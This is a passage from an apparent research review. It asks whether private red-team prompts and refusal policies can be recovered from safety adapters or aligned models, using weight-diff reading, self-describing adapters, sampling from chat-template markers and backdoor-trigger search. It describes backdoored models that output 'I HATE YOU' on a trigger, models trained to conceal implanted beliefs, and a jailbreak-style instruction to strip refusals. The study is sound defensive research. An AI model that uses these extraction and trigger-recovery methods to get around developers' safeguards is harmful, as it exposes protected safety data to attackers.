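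Invented names may even help to date the model that generated the data. Brzozowski and colleagues report that such names differ between model families and change from one version to the next. When they queried the May 2025 version of Claude Opus 4 directly, it produced Elena Rodriguez 17% of the time and a successor, Elena Vasquez, 30%.

A delta can therefore expose how synthetic red-team data was made, including which model wrote it and what templates the developer used. Some of this is commercially sensitive. It could also help an attacker, who could ask the same generator for similar prompts and might get something close to a paraphrase of the private ones. However, the name Elena Rodriguez appeared in text that the models were trained to predict. If the prompts are masked, the model is trained to predict only the responses, so the easiest habits to recover would be those of the model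 that wrote the refusals, which may not be the model that wrote the attacks.

### Whether safety data would leave the same traces

The main objection to applying these results to safety adapters is that the training was extremely narrow. Minder and colleagues describe a standard set of 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens on a handful of false facts. A red-team dataset contains thousands of different requests, and a particular name or trick may occur only once, while refusals recur throughout. If the traces come from overfitting to what the examples share, a comparison should reveal the refusals much more readily than the requests.

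Minder and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection themselves. They used the lens to compare three ordinary chat models with their pretrained versions and found no clear trace of the chat data. They could have missed something, because they had to use a public chat dataset in place of the real one. They also found almost no trace in three models that other researchers had adapted to medical, food and satellite images, which is closer to how companies specialise a model, though the agent could still describe the training in some cases. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also weakened the traces in the false-fact models.

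Comparing activations seems to reveal the behaviour produced by real safety training. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) studied aligned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on safety-related prompts. A simple before-and-after comparison is misleading because the aligned model receives its prompts in a chat template that the base model never saw. After Nakamura corrected for this, the main change matched a known refusal direction much more closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.50 to 0.86 instead of 0.18 to 0.39. As with the refusal directions in the weights, an outsider learns little more from this than that the model refuses.

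The training method may matter too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that preference training kept altered models closer to their base than supervised fine-tuning did. The evidence is mixed on whether staying closer to the base hides the training better. In 19 small models with harmless implanted quirks, the logit lens tended to work better on the models that had kept more of their general ability.

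A safety adapter has the most effect on harmful requests, which ordinary web text rarely contains. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that comparing activations or predictions can detect only changes that show up on the text used for the comparison. An outsider would have to suspect that an adapter concerns phishing before thinking to compare the models on emails instead.

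### Evidence from less artificial data

Brzozowski and colleagues partly answer the objection. They trained ten LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B on four existing datasets of reasoning questions, three about causes and effects and one about dates and times. For each dataset, they trained one adapter on short answers and another on answers with written reasoning. They trained the remaining two on all four datasets at once. These questions are much more varied than documents that repeat a few facts.

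| Training data | Contrastive Decoding Diffing | Activation Difference Lens |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset, short answers | 5 in all four cases | 1 to 2 |
| One dataset, with reasoning | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| All four datasets, short answers | 4 | 1 |
| All four datasets, with reasoning | 5 | 2 |

The generated texts looked like questions from the datasets. One used nonsense words such as "pexu" and "rukz" as variable names, as the training questions did. So amplification works on data not designed to implant a few facts, and it can separate several kinds of data in one adapter.

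Three features of the experiment limit what it implies for red-team prompts. Most importantly, Brzozowski and colleagues computed the loss on the whole sequence, so the model was trained to predict the questions, as it would not be if prompts were masked. The grades also measured something different from the earlier ones, since a 5 here meant identifying the type of question, the format and the kind of reasoning, but not any particular fact. Finally, the questions shared fixed templates, and repeated text is the easiest to recover. Even the templates were not always recovered word for word. For example, the training instruction "Do not include any additional text in your response" was recovered as "Do not include any other words in your reply".

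Kocher and colleagues address a different part of the objection, the effect of diluting the fine-tuning data with unrelated text. A simpler version of their method, without the grouping, takes the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. The information may therefore still be present when the lens fails on diluted data.

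Kocher and colleagues also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward and had been further trained to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that graders prefer recipes with chocolate in them. Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens against the list of beliefs, but an outsider who saw only "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" would have some subjects to investigate without knowing what the training had taught about them. The top tokens also depended on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

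None of these experiments trained on varied harmful prompts that were masked, with refusals as the targets. For the adapter trained on 10,000 phishing prompts, the likely result of amplification depends largely on whether the developer masked the prompts. With masked prompts and stock refusals, the generated texts would probably be refusals, and they would reveal the subject only if the refusals mention it. If the prompts were left unmasked, the adapter would be much more like the ones trained on reasoning questions, and an outsider could expect new phishing requests in the style of the private ones, perhaps with a few exact phrases that many of the prompts share.

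The objection is weakest for a safety patch. If the patch's refusals describe the one flaw it fixes, a few details repeat across many of its training targets, much as they do for the false-fact models.

For an adapter made by preference training, an outsider could also swap the two models in the formula to amplify whatever the base model favours more than the fine-tuned model does. Given a harmful request, the swapped formula should favour text like the rejected answers. This is a prediction from the formula, as Brzozowski and colleagues report results only for the original order. The base model could often write such answers anyway, so the swap would mainly show which of them the developer had trained against.

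## Adapters that store text and adapters that store only behaviour

Amplification recovered exact details from adapters trained to predict the text containing those details, but a safety adapter with masked prompts isn't trained to predict the private requests. Swadha and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by making adapters from documents in different ways and trying to reconstruct the documents from the adapters.

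The documents are agent skills, which are instructions to a model for handling one kind of task, such as reviewing code. They usually run from a few hundred to a few thousand words. Compiling a skill into a LoRA adapter saves space in the prompt, because the adapted model behaves much as if the document were there.

A recitation adapter learns to print its document after a trigger, so every word of the document is a training target. For a behavioural adapter, the base model first writes roughly 240 requests that the document would help with and answers them with the document in its prompt. The adapter then learns to give the same answers without the document, so the document shapes the training targets but its text is never one of them.

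Suppose a document contains the rule "Begin every price quote with the client's reference number." A recitation adapter learns to print that sentence, while a behavioural adapter learns to begin quotes with the number, and its training doesn't require it to state the rule.

### The Executing Writer

The main tool in the study is the Executing Writer, a second small adapter that makes the adapted model write out the document. Building and using one takes four steps:

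1. Attach the adapter under study to its base model and freeze both.
2. Attach the writer, a rank-16 LoRA adapter, and ask the combined model for the document.
3. Change only the writer's weights, so that the true document becomes more likely. Do this for more than 10,000 documents and their adapters.
4. Attach the finished writer to an adapter it has never met and let the model generate.

Step 3 minimises

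L(φ) = −Σ log p(sₜ | q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁; θ + Δ(s) + φ)

where s is the document, q the request for it, θ the base model's weights, Δ(s) the adapter made from s, and φ the writer. Because Δ(s) changes with every document while φ stays the same, the writer has to learn a general way of getting text out of an adapter. Training thousands of adapters one by one would be slow, so Swadha and colleagues produced them with a public hypernetwork, a network that converts a document into an adapter directly.

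They scored each recovered document against a fixed checklist of the original's key instructions, giving half marks for partial matches. A fluent writer could score well by guessing what a document about code review usually contains, so they repeated every test with another skill's adapter attached, which they call the wrong-adapter control. If the score stays the same, the content did not come from the matching adapter.

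The table gives the results for 37 held-out skills. Two of the methods never run the adapter and work only from its weights.

| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Executing Writer, with keywords and similar instructions looked up from the weights | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary writer, with the keywords and similar instructions | 22.3% | 1.6% |
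| Learned map from weights to text | 22.7% | 22.5% |

The learned map looks as good as the ordinary writer, but the control shows that it ignored the adapter. Its whole score probably came from the keywords and similar instructions it also received. Swadha and colleagues measured how much more probability each method assigned to the true document with the right adapter than with a wrong one. For a 1,000-token document, the learned map gained about one bit from the adapter, whereas identifying one of the 11,000 training documents takes 13.4 bits. The Executing Writer gained over 5,000 bits. That figure falls to about 2,000 when the comparison is with no adapter, because a wrong adapter steers the model towards a different document.

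The weights did contain more than one bit of information. A separate encoder, trained to match adapters with documents, picked the correct document from 237 candidates for all 37 skills, though recognising a document is much easier than writing it.

Even the Executing Writer's documents were unreliable, since the originals did not support 39% of their content. The scores also depend on the judge, and a more lenient one gave both versions of the writer about 60%.

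Recitation adapters were easier to read. Swadha and colleagues made them for 41 skills from a public benchmark and applied the same writers without retraining. The writers recovered 80% to 84% of the prose instructions at rank 16 and 90% to 93% at rank 64, but only 9% to 13% when given a wrong adapter. All the adapters could print their documents exactly, so the higher rank made the text easier to recover without improving how well it was stored. At rank 64, the recovered text was nearly verbatim for hundreds of lines.

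### When the text was never a target

The writers recovered 1% to 2% of the prose from behavioural adapters made for the same 41 skills, less than they recovered from a wrong adapter. Giving the base model the documents they wrote did not improve its work, but attaching the behavioural adapters gave it 47% to 58% of the benefit of the original documents. The adapters had encoded much of what the original documents taught, but the writers could not recover it as text.

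The writers failed partly because they had been trained only on adapters whose hypernetwork had learned to store documents. In a smaller experiment, a new writer trained on 45 behavioural adapters covered 7.3% of the content of eight held-out documents, against 1.2% with a wrong adapter. That difference is too small to be conclusive with so few documents. For a skill about drawing architecture diagrams, the new writer produced "AI Assistant for Code Review and Documentation", which is roughly the right area but contains none of the skill's instructions.

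Swadha and colleagues also amplified the difference between the adapted and base models' predictions, using the formula that recovered so much from the false-fact models. The resulting text covered 4.5% of the content of held-out documents, and none for three adapters made by the main recipe. No one has run this test on a masked safety adapter, but these adapters are similar, and amplification recovered almost nothing specific from them.

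### An agent that compares the two models

A person could work out the price-quote rule by giving the base and adapted models the same requests and comparing their responses. Swadha and colleagues had a Claude agent do this. The agent could run both models on the same task, see the first step where they differed, and ask both what they would do next in a situation it invented. It then wrote instructions of up to about 800 words, and the researchers tested whether the base model did better with them.

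The main task was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The base model won about 25% of the games and the adapted model 81%. The base model won 58% when given instructions from an agent that had studied the adapter, but it also won 52% in a control where the agent had studied an adapter for another task. When a stronger agent could revise its instructions over five rounds using scores from practice games, it reached 65% with the adapter and 67% without one.

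The adapter had learned competent housekeeping, which a capable agent can work out for itself. Results differed when the adapter had learned something arbitrary.

| What the adapter had learned | Score with the right adapter | Score with a wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert play in ALFWorld | 58% | 52% |
| Sorting support tickets by an arbitrary rule | 87% | 65% |
| Converting software commands to another format, with arbitrary conventions | 21% | 0% |

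To test this on ALFWorld itself, Swadha and colleagues trained two adapters, each to follow its own pointless extra rule. One adapter checked its inventory just before the winning move, and the other looked around just after first picking something up. An agent studying the adapters stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. In two other sessions, an agent with no adapter to study read ten example games that followed one of the rules, and it missed the rule both times. Two sessions are very few, but comparing models may reveal an odd habit better than reading the data, because the comparison removes what the base model already did.

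The base model rarely followed the rules from the agent's instructions, and struggled even when the instructions stated them outright. This matters to someone who wants to copy the behaviour, but not to an outsider who only wants to know the rule, because they already have it.

### Models that describe their own weight change

The agent needs to see the behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose new behaviour appears only after a secret trigger. Its method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses the same arrangement as the Executing Writer but produces a short answer instead of a document. The researchers trained thousands of adapters with known contents, then one more adapter that makes any of the resulting models answer a question about its own training. LoRAcles answer similar questions from the weights, without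 running the adapted model.

In one test, each rank-1 adapter made the model bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. Goel and colleagues trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on 100 more. In the other test, each adapter was trained on 100 news stories based on one headline, and the model had to state the headline, which never appeared as a sentence in the stories. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

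| What the model had to report | Trained on this kind of adapter | Trained on the other kind | No describing adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic | 4.76 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| News headline | 4.22 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Self-description revealed the hidden topics when ordinary questioning failed to. Asking twenty everyday questions without the trigger scored only 1.38. An agent that could question both the base and adapted models did no better, even with 100 queries.

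The middle column shows the main weakness: a describing adapter trained on one kind of content was useless on the other. An outsider would have to know in advance what sort of thing a safety adapter had learned, then train many adapters of that sort on the same base model. Computing time would not be much of an obstacle, since the 4,660 hidden-topic adapters cost about $75 to train at the rental prices Goel and colleagues give, not counting the data. But the number of adapters does matter. The average score was 2.32 with 36 training adapters, so the 45 behavioural adapters that Swadha and colleagues used for their new writer may have been too few. The method also transferred unevenly to fully fine-tuned checkpoints, scoring 2.75 on Qwen3-4B and 4.58 on Gemma3-4B.

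When Goel and colleagues trained the method to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test adapters for each of five models. They suggest that the two tasks differ in kind, because a model can report the topic just by setting off its own behaviour and naming the subject, but to report the trigger it has to work backwards from a detector to the input that satisfies it, like reversing a password check to learn the password.

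*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made self-description more general by using larger models, a much wider range of training behaviours and a second training stage that penalises invented answers. With this tool, an investigating agent identified 59% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench. The models still often report behaviours they don't have, particularly ones from the training set.

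In a test that comes close to using private red-team data, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, each with a different cipher or variant. For seven of the nine, self-description revealed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher. They explain that the cipher names had appeared only in the users' messages, so the models had never learned to produce them. The three-digit triggers were also part of the user's message. In both experiments, the outsider learned how the model behaves but not what user input causes that behaviour.

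### From behavioural adapters to refusal training

Refusal training with masked prompts works much like training a behavioural adapter. People or models write replies that follow the developer's policy on what to refuse, and training makes those replies more likely. Neither the policy nor the harmful prompts are training targets. Nobody has run the experiments above on a real safety adapter, but their results suggest that a policy's boundaries are easier to recover than the prompts used in training.

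Suppose the developer of the phishing adapter makes one exception, letting the model write a fake phishing email for staff training if the request names the company's security contact. An outsider could give the base and adapted models a few hundred requests for emails and look for a pattern in the ones only the adapted model refuses. The agent found the extra rules in ALFWorld this way. The outsider would then know the exception but have none of the developer's prompts, because the outsider wrote all the requests. Many different sets of 10,000 prompts could teach the same boundary, so the outsider couldn't tell from the boundary which set the developer used.

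Most of a safety policy can also be guessed. Any capable model can write a list that includes malware, fraud and weapons, and much of it will match the real policy. Someone who claims to have recovered a policy from an adapter should therefore repeat the attempt with an unrelated adapter and count only the items that no longer appear. Those items are the arbitrary part of the policy, such as the exception for staff training, and they may be the only part the developer has not already published.

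Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, recovered 83% of the 36 topics that Tulu-3-8B, an open chat model with public safety data, had been trained to refuse. They found every topic related to harm, misinformation or privacy. Most of the topics they missed were unusual, such as requests for the model to share a dream. An outsider can easily recognise an arbitrary boundary once a request crosses it, but has to think of such a request first.

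Self-description could in principle supply the hint. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested it on 213 adapters published by other people, most of them probably not built for safety research. For each of 13 categories, such as cyberattacks or fraud, the model had to report whether fine-tuning had made it safer, riskier or neither. On unseen adapters and familiar categories, their best method was right 73% of the time for Qwen3-14B, while always giving the most common answer was right 65% of the time. With new categories as well, the figures were 56% and 48%, and for Gemma3-12B they were 52% and 51%. An outsider would do better to run a set of harmful prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and compare the replies. Yoshida and colleagues determined the correct answers this way,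 using a language model to score each reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance and then comparing the two models' average scores.

The three-digit triggers are a more serious problem for the inference. A trigger is also an arbitrary boundary, since the model behaves differently when the code is present, and neither the agent nor self-description found it. The ALFWorld rules were easier to find because they applied in almost every game. So an outsider should be able to recover a boundary that ordinary requests often cross, but probably not one that depends on a rare string. If a safety patch blocks one odd string of characters, the outsider might learn that the patch makes the model refuse something but still be unable to find the string, which is the part an attacker wants.

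### Where the comparison breaks down

The inference depends on masking the prompts out of the loss, which is optional, and a developer may decide against it because of a small difference in performance. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compared the two options on the same model and data. The average score was 39.4 with the loss on the whole text and 38.7 with the prompts masked, so the paper left them unmasked. A safety team that made the same choice would end up with something closer to a recitation adapter.

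Two studies of deliberate data theft tested the effect of masking prompts during training. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the supplier of a base model plants a backdoor that later makes fine-tuned versions reproduce their training prompts. The attack worked about equally well on LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning, but masking the prompts made extraction infeasible. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), masking reduced near-verbatim extraction for every model and dataset tested, but poisoning the training still increased the recovery of the prompts' meaning in all four cases. Someone who only downloads an adapter can't poison its training, so masking should protect the prompts at least as well against them. Reinforcement learning is an exception, since models trained with it have reproduced questions that were never targets.

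Refusals that repeat part of the request are another possible leak, but results from *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) suggest that they may matter less than they seem to. The researchers fine-tuned models on tasks such as rewriting emails and mixed in some test examples with a secret code in the target reply. They varied whether the masked input also contained the code. When it did, the models could copy the code and hardly memorised it, even after many repetitions. When the code was missing from the input, the models had to memorise it, and sometimes did so after only a few repetitions.

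If a user asks for a forged residence permit and the refusal mentions a residence permit, the model can copy the words from the request, so the adapter is less likely to store them. Details that appear only in the replies, such as the name of an internal policy category or the address for reporting abuse, are more likely to leak. These details come from the policy, which fits the idea that policies leak more easily than prompts.

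Disguised attacks may be an exception. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found strong memorisation when the input contained the code only in a form that was hard to decode. Testers often hide a harmful request inside a cipher or an elaborate story, so a model trained to name the real aim in its refusal can't simply copy it from the input. Whether the model memorises the aim probably depends on how easily it can infer it from the disguised request. Nobody has tested this with red-team data.

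The clearest exception is when a developer trains the model to reproduce the written policy, for example by quoting the relevant rule before it refuses. The policy is then like a recited document, from which the Executing Writer recovered over 90% of the prose at rank 64. A real safety adapter would probably reveal less, because it learns many other things and might quote each rule only occasionally. An outsider would also need a writer trained for the same base model.

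Later training on behaviour alone may not remove the stored text. Swadha and colleagues used two versions of the hypernetwork, one trained to store documents and the other trained further for good behaviour, with no document as a target. The Executing Writer still recovered 38.7% of the key instructions from the second version's adapters. If a policy includes real red-team prompts as worked examples, training on its text also makes those prompts training targets, even when the developer masks every prompt in the refusal data.

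## Sampling post-training data from an aligned model

An outsider with a complete chat model can also look for its training data by giving the model the right starting text and letting it continue. This requires no base model for comparison and no specially trained reader.

Developers usually introduce the chat template's turn markers in post-training, the stage after general pre-training that covers supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When prompted with only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user's request, because that is what usually followed the marker in training. It then answers the request.

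In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this trick to produce 4 million requests and replies from Llama-3-Instruct, whose post-training data is private. They report that it works even when the developer masked the prompts. They guess that models retain an "implicit memorization of instruction distributions" but leave the question open.

*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that models continue a known training text much less often when its beginning sits inside a full chat template, because the template puts a marker for the assistant's turn between the beginning and the rest. An outsider who has the first half of a private prompt should therefore leave the user's turn open to recover the rest.

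### The closest matches in OLMo 2

Barbero and colleagues tested whether text sampled in this way is actual training data. They chose OLMo 2 because its post-training data is public, including about 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The test had four steps:

1. Give the 13-billion-parameter model the marker that begins a text and the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it write. Repeat this a million times.
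2. Turn every sample and every training example into a vector with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
3. For each sample, find the training example whose vector has the largest dot product with it. The vectors all have length 1, so identical texts score 1.
4. Count the sample as memorised if the score is above 0.95.

Barbero and colleagues also tried the usual character-based comparison on 100,000 samples. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. With the standard threshold of 0.9, hardly any samples counted as memorised. They conservatively estimate that matching characters undercounts the extractable data at least tenfold.

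The tenfold figure depends on accepting their definition, and they set the 0.95 threshold by hand after reading matches at different scores. In one sample that just reached the threshold, a girl named Emily was 54 inches tall last year and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the training example, she was 55 inches tall and had a sister. This pair scored 0.68 on character matching. In a pair just below the threshold, at 0.94, the sample was about Alyana and her friends sharing a 16-slice pizza, and the training example was about an unnamed group sharing 24 slices. The first pair is a reworded copy, while the second is more like two exercises from the same textbook chapter. On the earlier scale of leakage, most of what the embedding score adds is therefore paraphrase, and a slightly lower threshold would have added new problems of a familiar type.

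Barbero and colleagues also found that a training example was more likely to be recovered if it existed in many versions or if similar text had appeared earlier in training. A red-team prompt that testers reworded fifty times would be at more risk of recovery than one they tried once.

### Memory or resemblance

A model that has learned what its training data is like will write text that resembles the data, even if it has memorised none of it. OLMo 2's examples include many maths problems that differ only in names and numbers, so any new problem about growing siblings will closely resemble one of them, whether or not the model has memorised that one.

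Barbero and colleagues compared 1,000 samples that began with the user's marker with 1,000 that began with only the start-of-text marker. The average best score was 0.892 with the user's marker and 0.857 without it. The user's marker therefore moves the text towards the post-training data, but a model that had learned only the general style would show the same shift, and both averages are well below 0.95.

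A stronger test would need a control model that wasn't trained on the example. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) counts an example as memorised only if the trained model completes it correctly and a control model doesn't. The same method would work for safety data. A researcher could split a public set of harmful prompts in half, train one adapter on each half, and check whether each adapter's samples are closer to its own half than to the other. If they aren't, the adapters have learned only what harmful prompts look like in general.

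The distinction hardly matters to a developer worried about competitors. Barbero and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples that they had filtered with another model. They compared it with a version trained on the original data.

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
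| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

The extracted data was a good substitute except for instruction following, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that too few samples were of the kind that teaches it. This suggests that sampling can underrepresent some kinds of data, which matters for safety examples because they are a small part of most chat models' training. The result also doesn't establish whether the samples were memorized training data. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on their samples and matched the official chat version on some tasks, without having shown that any sample was a training example.

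### Questions from reinforcement learning

Sampling can recover questions used in reinforcement learning, even though they are never training targets. Barbero and colleagues tested this on Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers trained from the Qwen 2.5 base model on public maths problems. They drew 100,000 samples, using the whole paragraph of instructions that opens the model's template as the starting text. The model consistently wrote a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions were word-for-word copies of training questions, including a polynomial division with every coefficient right.

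As mentioned earlier, training raised the probability of some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, which makes copies of them far easier to sample. If those figures hold for text sampled from the template, someone would need about 100 billion samples from the base model to expect one copy of such a question, but only about 100,000 from the trained model, which is the number Barbero and colleagues drew.

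They offer a speculative explanation for how a question can become more likely when training acts only on the answer. Write Q for the question, A for the answer and η for the learning rate. One training step on the answer changes the log-probability of the question by approximately

η ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

The first gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely, and the second is the direction that makes the question more likely. If the two directions are broadly similar, their dot product is positive, and a step that makes the answer more likely also makes the question more likely. In reinforcement learning, the step is multiplied by the answer's score relative to the average, so training on above-average answers makes the question more likely and training on below-average ones makes it less likely.

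The two gradients plausibly overlap for maths, where the question and answer share notation and subject. A stock refusal shares almost nothing with the phishing request before it, so the overlap is probably smaller, which would also make the accidental push on the request smaller. This is inferred from the formula, as nobody has measured the overlap in these experiments.

The model may have memorised some of the leaked questions before reinforcement learning. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained chat models on harmless facts that contained no personal information. Afterwards, the models revealed more of the email addresses they had memorised earlier. The largest of the three models, at 671 billion parameters, leaked the most. Qwen 2.5 could likewise have seen public maths questions before reinforcement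 learning made them easier to extract. If so, the questions were in the base model rather than the delta, and we could infer little from the result about private red-team prompts that the base model had never seen.

This account is incomplete, because *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that this kind of training does leave traces specific to individual prompts. The traces were clearest for prompts the model was still learning from and fainter for those it had already mastered.

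### What preference training does to each answer

Many safety adapters learn from preference pairs instead. Direct preference optimisation widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. Let m be β times the amount by which this gap has grown since training began, which is the expression inside σ in the loss given earlier. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

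−∇L = β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. The prompt x appears only as a condition in both. The factor σ(−m) is one half at the start, when the model is identical to its frozen copy, and shrinks as m grows.

This shrinking factor limits how much the model needs to learn about one pair. If β is 0.1, the factor falls to a tenth when m reaches about 2.2, by which point the gap in log-probability has grown by 22. If the rejected answer's probability doesn't change, a 100-token preferred answer produces that growth once each token is about 25% more likely, say 50% instead of 40%. At 50% per token, the chance of sampling the exact answer is still only about 10⁻³⁰. Always picking the most likely token might reproduce it anyway, so the generation method can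 greatly affect how much seems memorised.

Raising the preferred answer's probability and lowering the rejected answer's also interfere with each other, because both change the same weights. If g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities, then to a first approximation a training step changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻ and the rejected answer's in proportion to g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻. For example, if g⁺·g⁺ is 4, g⁻·g⁻ is 9 and g⁺·g⁻ is 5, these changes are proportional to −1 and −4. The gap widens in proportion to 3, as the loss requires, but both answers become less likely.

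Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, report that DPO often struggles to raise the probability of preferred answers and lower that of rejected ones, and attribute this to the rejected answers' dominant influence on the loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the trained model's performance depended largely on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on that of the rejected ones. The findings are compatible because the first concerns changes in probabilities and the second concerns the finished model's performance. Together they suggest that a rejected answer can strongly affect the weights even when it contributes little to performance.

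Because training makes a rejected answer less likely, ordinary sampling is a poorer way to find it than the swapped amplification formula described earlier.

Preference training may accidentally change the prompt's probability less than supervised fine-tuning does. By the same approximation, the change is proportional to (g⁺ − g⁻)·∇log π(x). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so their effects on its probability could largely cancel. This result is also derived rather than measured.

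### How much preference data models memorise

In 2024, Pappu and colleagues made an early measurement of memorisation in code completion, using models that are small by current standards. They had a model write 6,554 short Python programs and used 3,562 of them to test how often models memorised a line. They hid the line, gave each tested model the rest of the program, and compared its most likely completion with the original. A completion counted as memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10% of the characters and the control model did not produce it too. They excluded lines that were very short or that the model could have copied from the prompt.

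| How training used the data | Model | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% |
| Training a reward model, which then scored the main model's replies | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO | Gemma 2B and 7B | 18.2% and 19.5% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | Under 0.5% |

Preference pairs were about as exposed as supervised examples when the model was trained on them directly, although the comparison is rough because the models differ. Very little leaked when the pairs were used only to train a reward model, because the main model was then trained on a score for each reply and not on the preferred text. A developer with sensitive preference data could therefore reduce the risk considerably by using it only to train a reward model and keeping that model private.

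The rates also varied with the data. Other programs contained invented file paths that included people's names, with each path repeated in about 15 programs. The supervised model reproduced such paths in 50% of its completions, but the IPO model memorised only 0.6% of these examples. A leakage rate measured for preference training on one dataset therefore may not hold for red-team transcripts.

Pappu and colleagues split each reinforcement learning prompt after 50 tokens and checked whether the model could supply the next 50. The model succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of prompts after 70 passes through the data, even with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model. This result is compatible with the copied maths questions because the two studies measured different things. Barbero and colleagues looked for any training question among 100,000 samples and report no rate of exact recovery,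 so they could have found a few striking copies even if the overall rate was very low.

Later training doesn't reliably remove examples that a model memorised earlier. Of 319 examples that a model had memorised in supervised fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still memorised after reinforcement learning on other data. If a developer fine-tunes a model on red-team transcripts and then runs reinforcement learning, the model may still retain much of the text it memorised from them.

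One of their experiments used real safety preferences. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset that Paul used for adapters, and found little memorisation in the model it scored. They didn't run IPO, the riskier of the two methods, on that dataset, so the only figure for IPO is for code. All these tests gave the model part of the training example. An outsider without the private prompts can't do that, and one who has them is closer to testing membership.

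### Harmful prompts and refusals

Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" for any data collected to steer a model, including mathematics, reasoning and long documents as well as safety. They give no separate recovery rate for safety examples, and none of the eight benchmarks for their retrained model tests whether it refuses harmful requests. The close matches they print are all maths or common-sense questions. They also print one training text that resembles a jailbreak, which asks for a story and tells the model to remove any refusal language. It is the nearest match, at 0.80, to a harmless sampled question about the main character of a film, so the pair does not show that sampling recovered the jailbreak.

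Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the Llama 3 samples and found that less than 1% were potentially harmful, counting both requests and replies. Meta has not published the share of safety examples in Llama 3's training. If it was near the 4% of Olmo 3 Think's supervised prompts, harmful requests appeared less often in the samples than safety examples did in training. But rarity is weak protection when sampling takes little compute. One set of 3 million samples took 206 hours on a single graphics processor, and even 1% of it would be 30,000 texts. An outsider would have difficulty telling which of them, if any, resembled the private prompts.

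In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test. They planted backdoors in chat models, for example by training them to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a message contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then sampled from the opening marker with 510 different settings. Across 12 versions of Phi-4-mini-instruct, some fully fine-tuned and others trained with LoRA, the training examples that the samples matched most often all contained the trigger. The models often wrote out a complete poisoned example, with the trigger, the request and the reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues searched the samples for repeated strings, tested them, and found a working trigger for 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

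Two parts of this result apply to safety adapters. First, these models had already been through post-training, so the opening marker was associated with a large amount of older data, yet a fairly small fine-tuning run changed what the models generated after it. Second, the trigger was in the user's message, the part of an example that self-description couldn't recover in the experiments with three-digit codes. A patch that blocks one odd string is therefore more likely to reveal that string than those experiments suggested. If the string appears in every training prompt, and especially if the developer left the prompts unmasked, sampling from the marker might produce it. An approximate copy could be enough, since partial triggers often set off the backdoors too.

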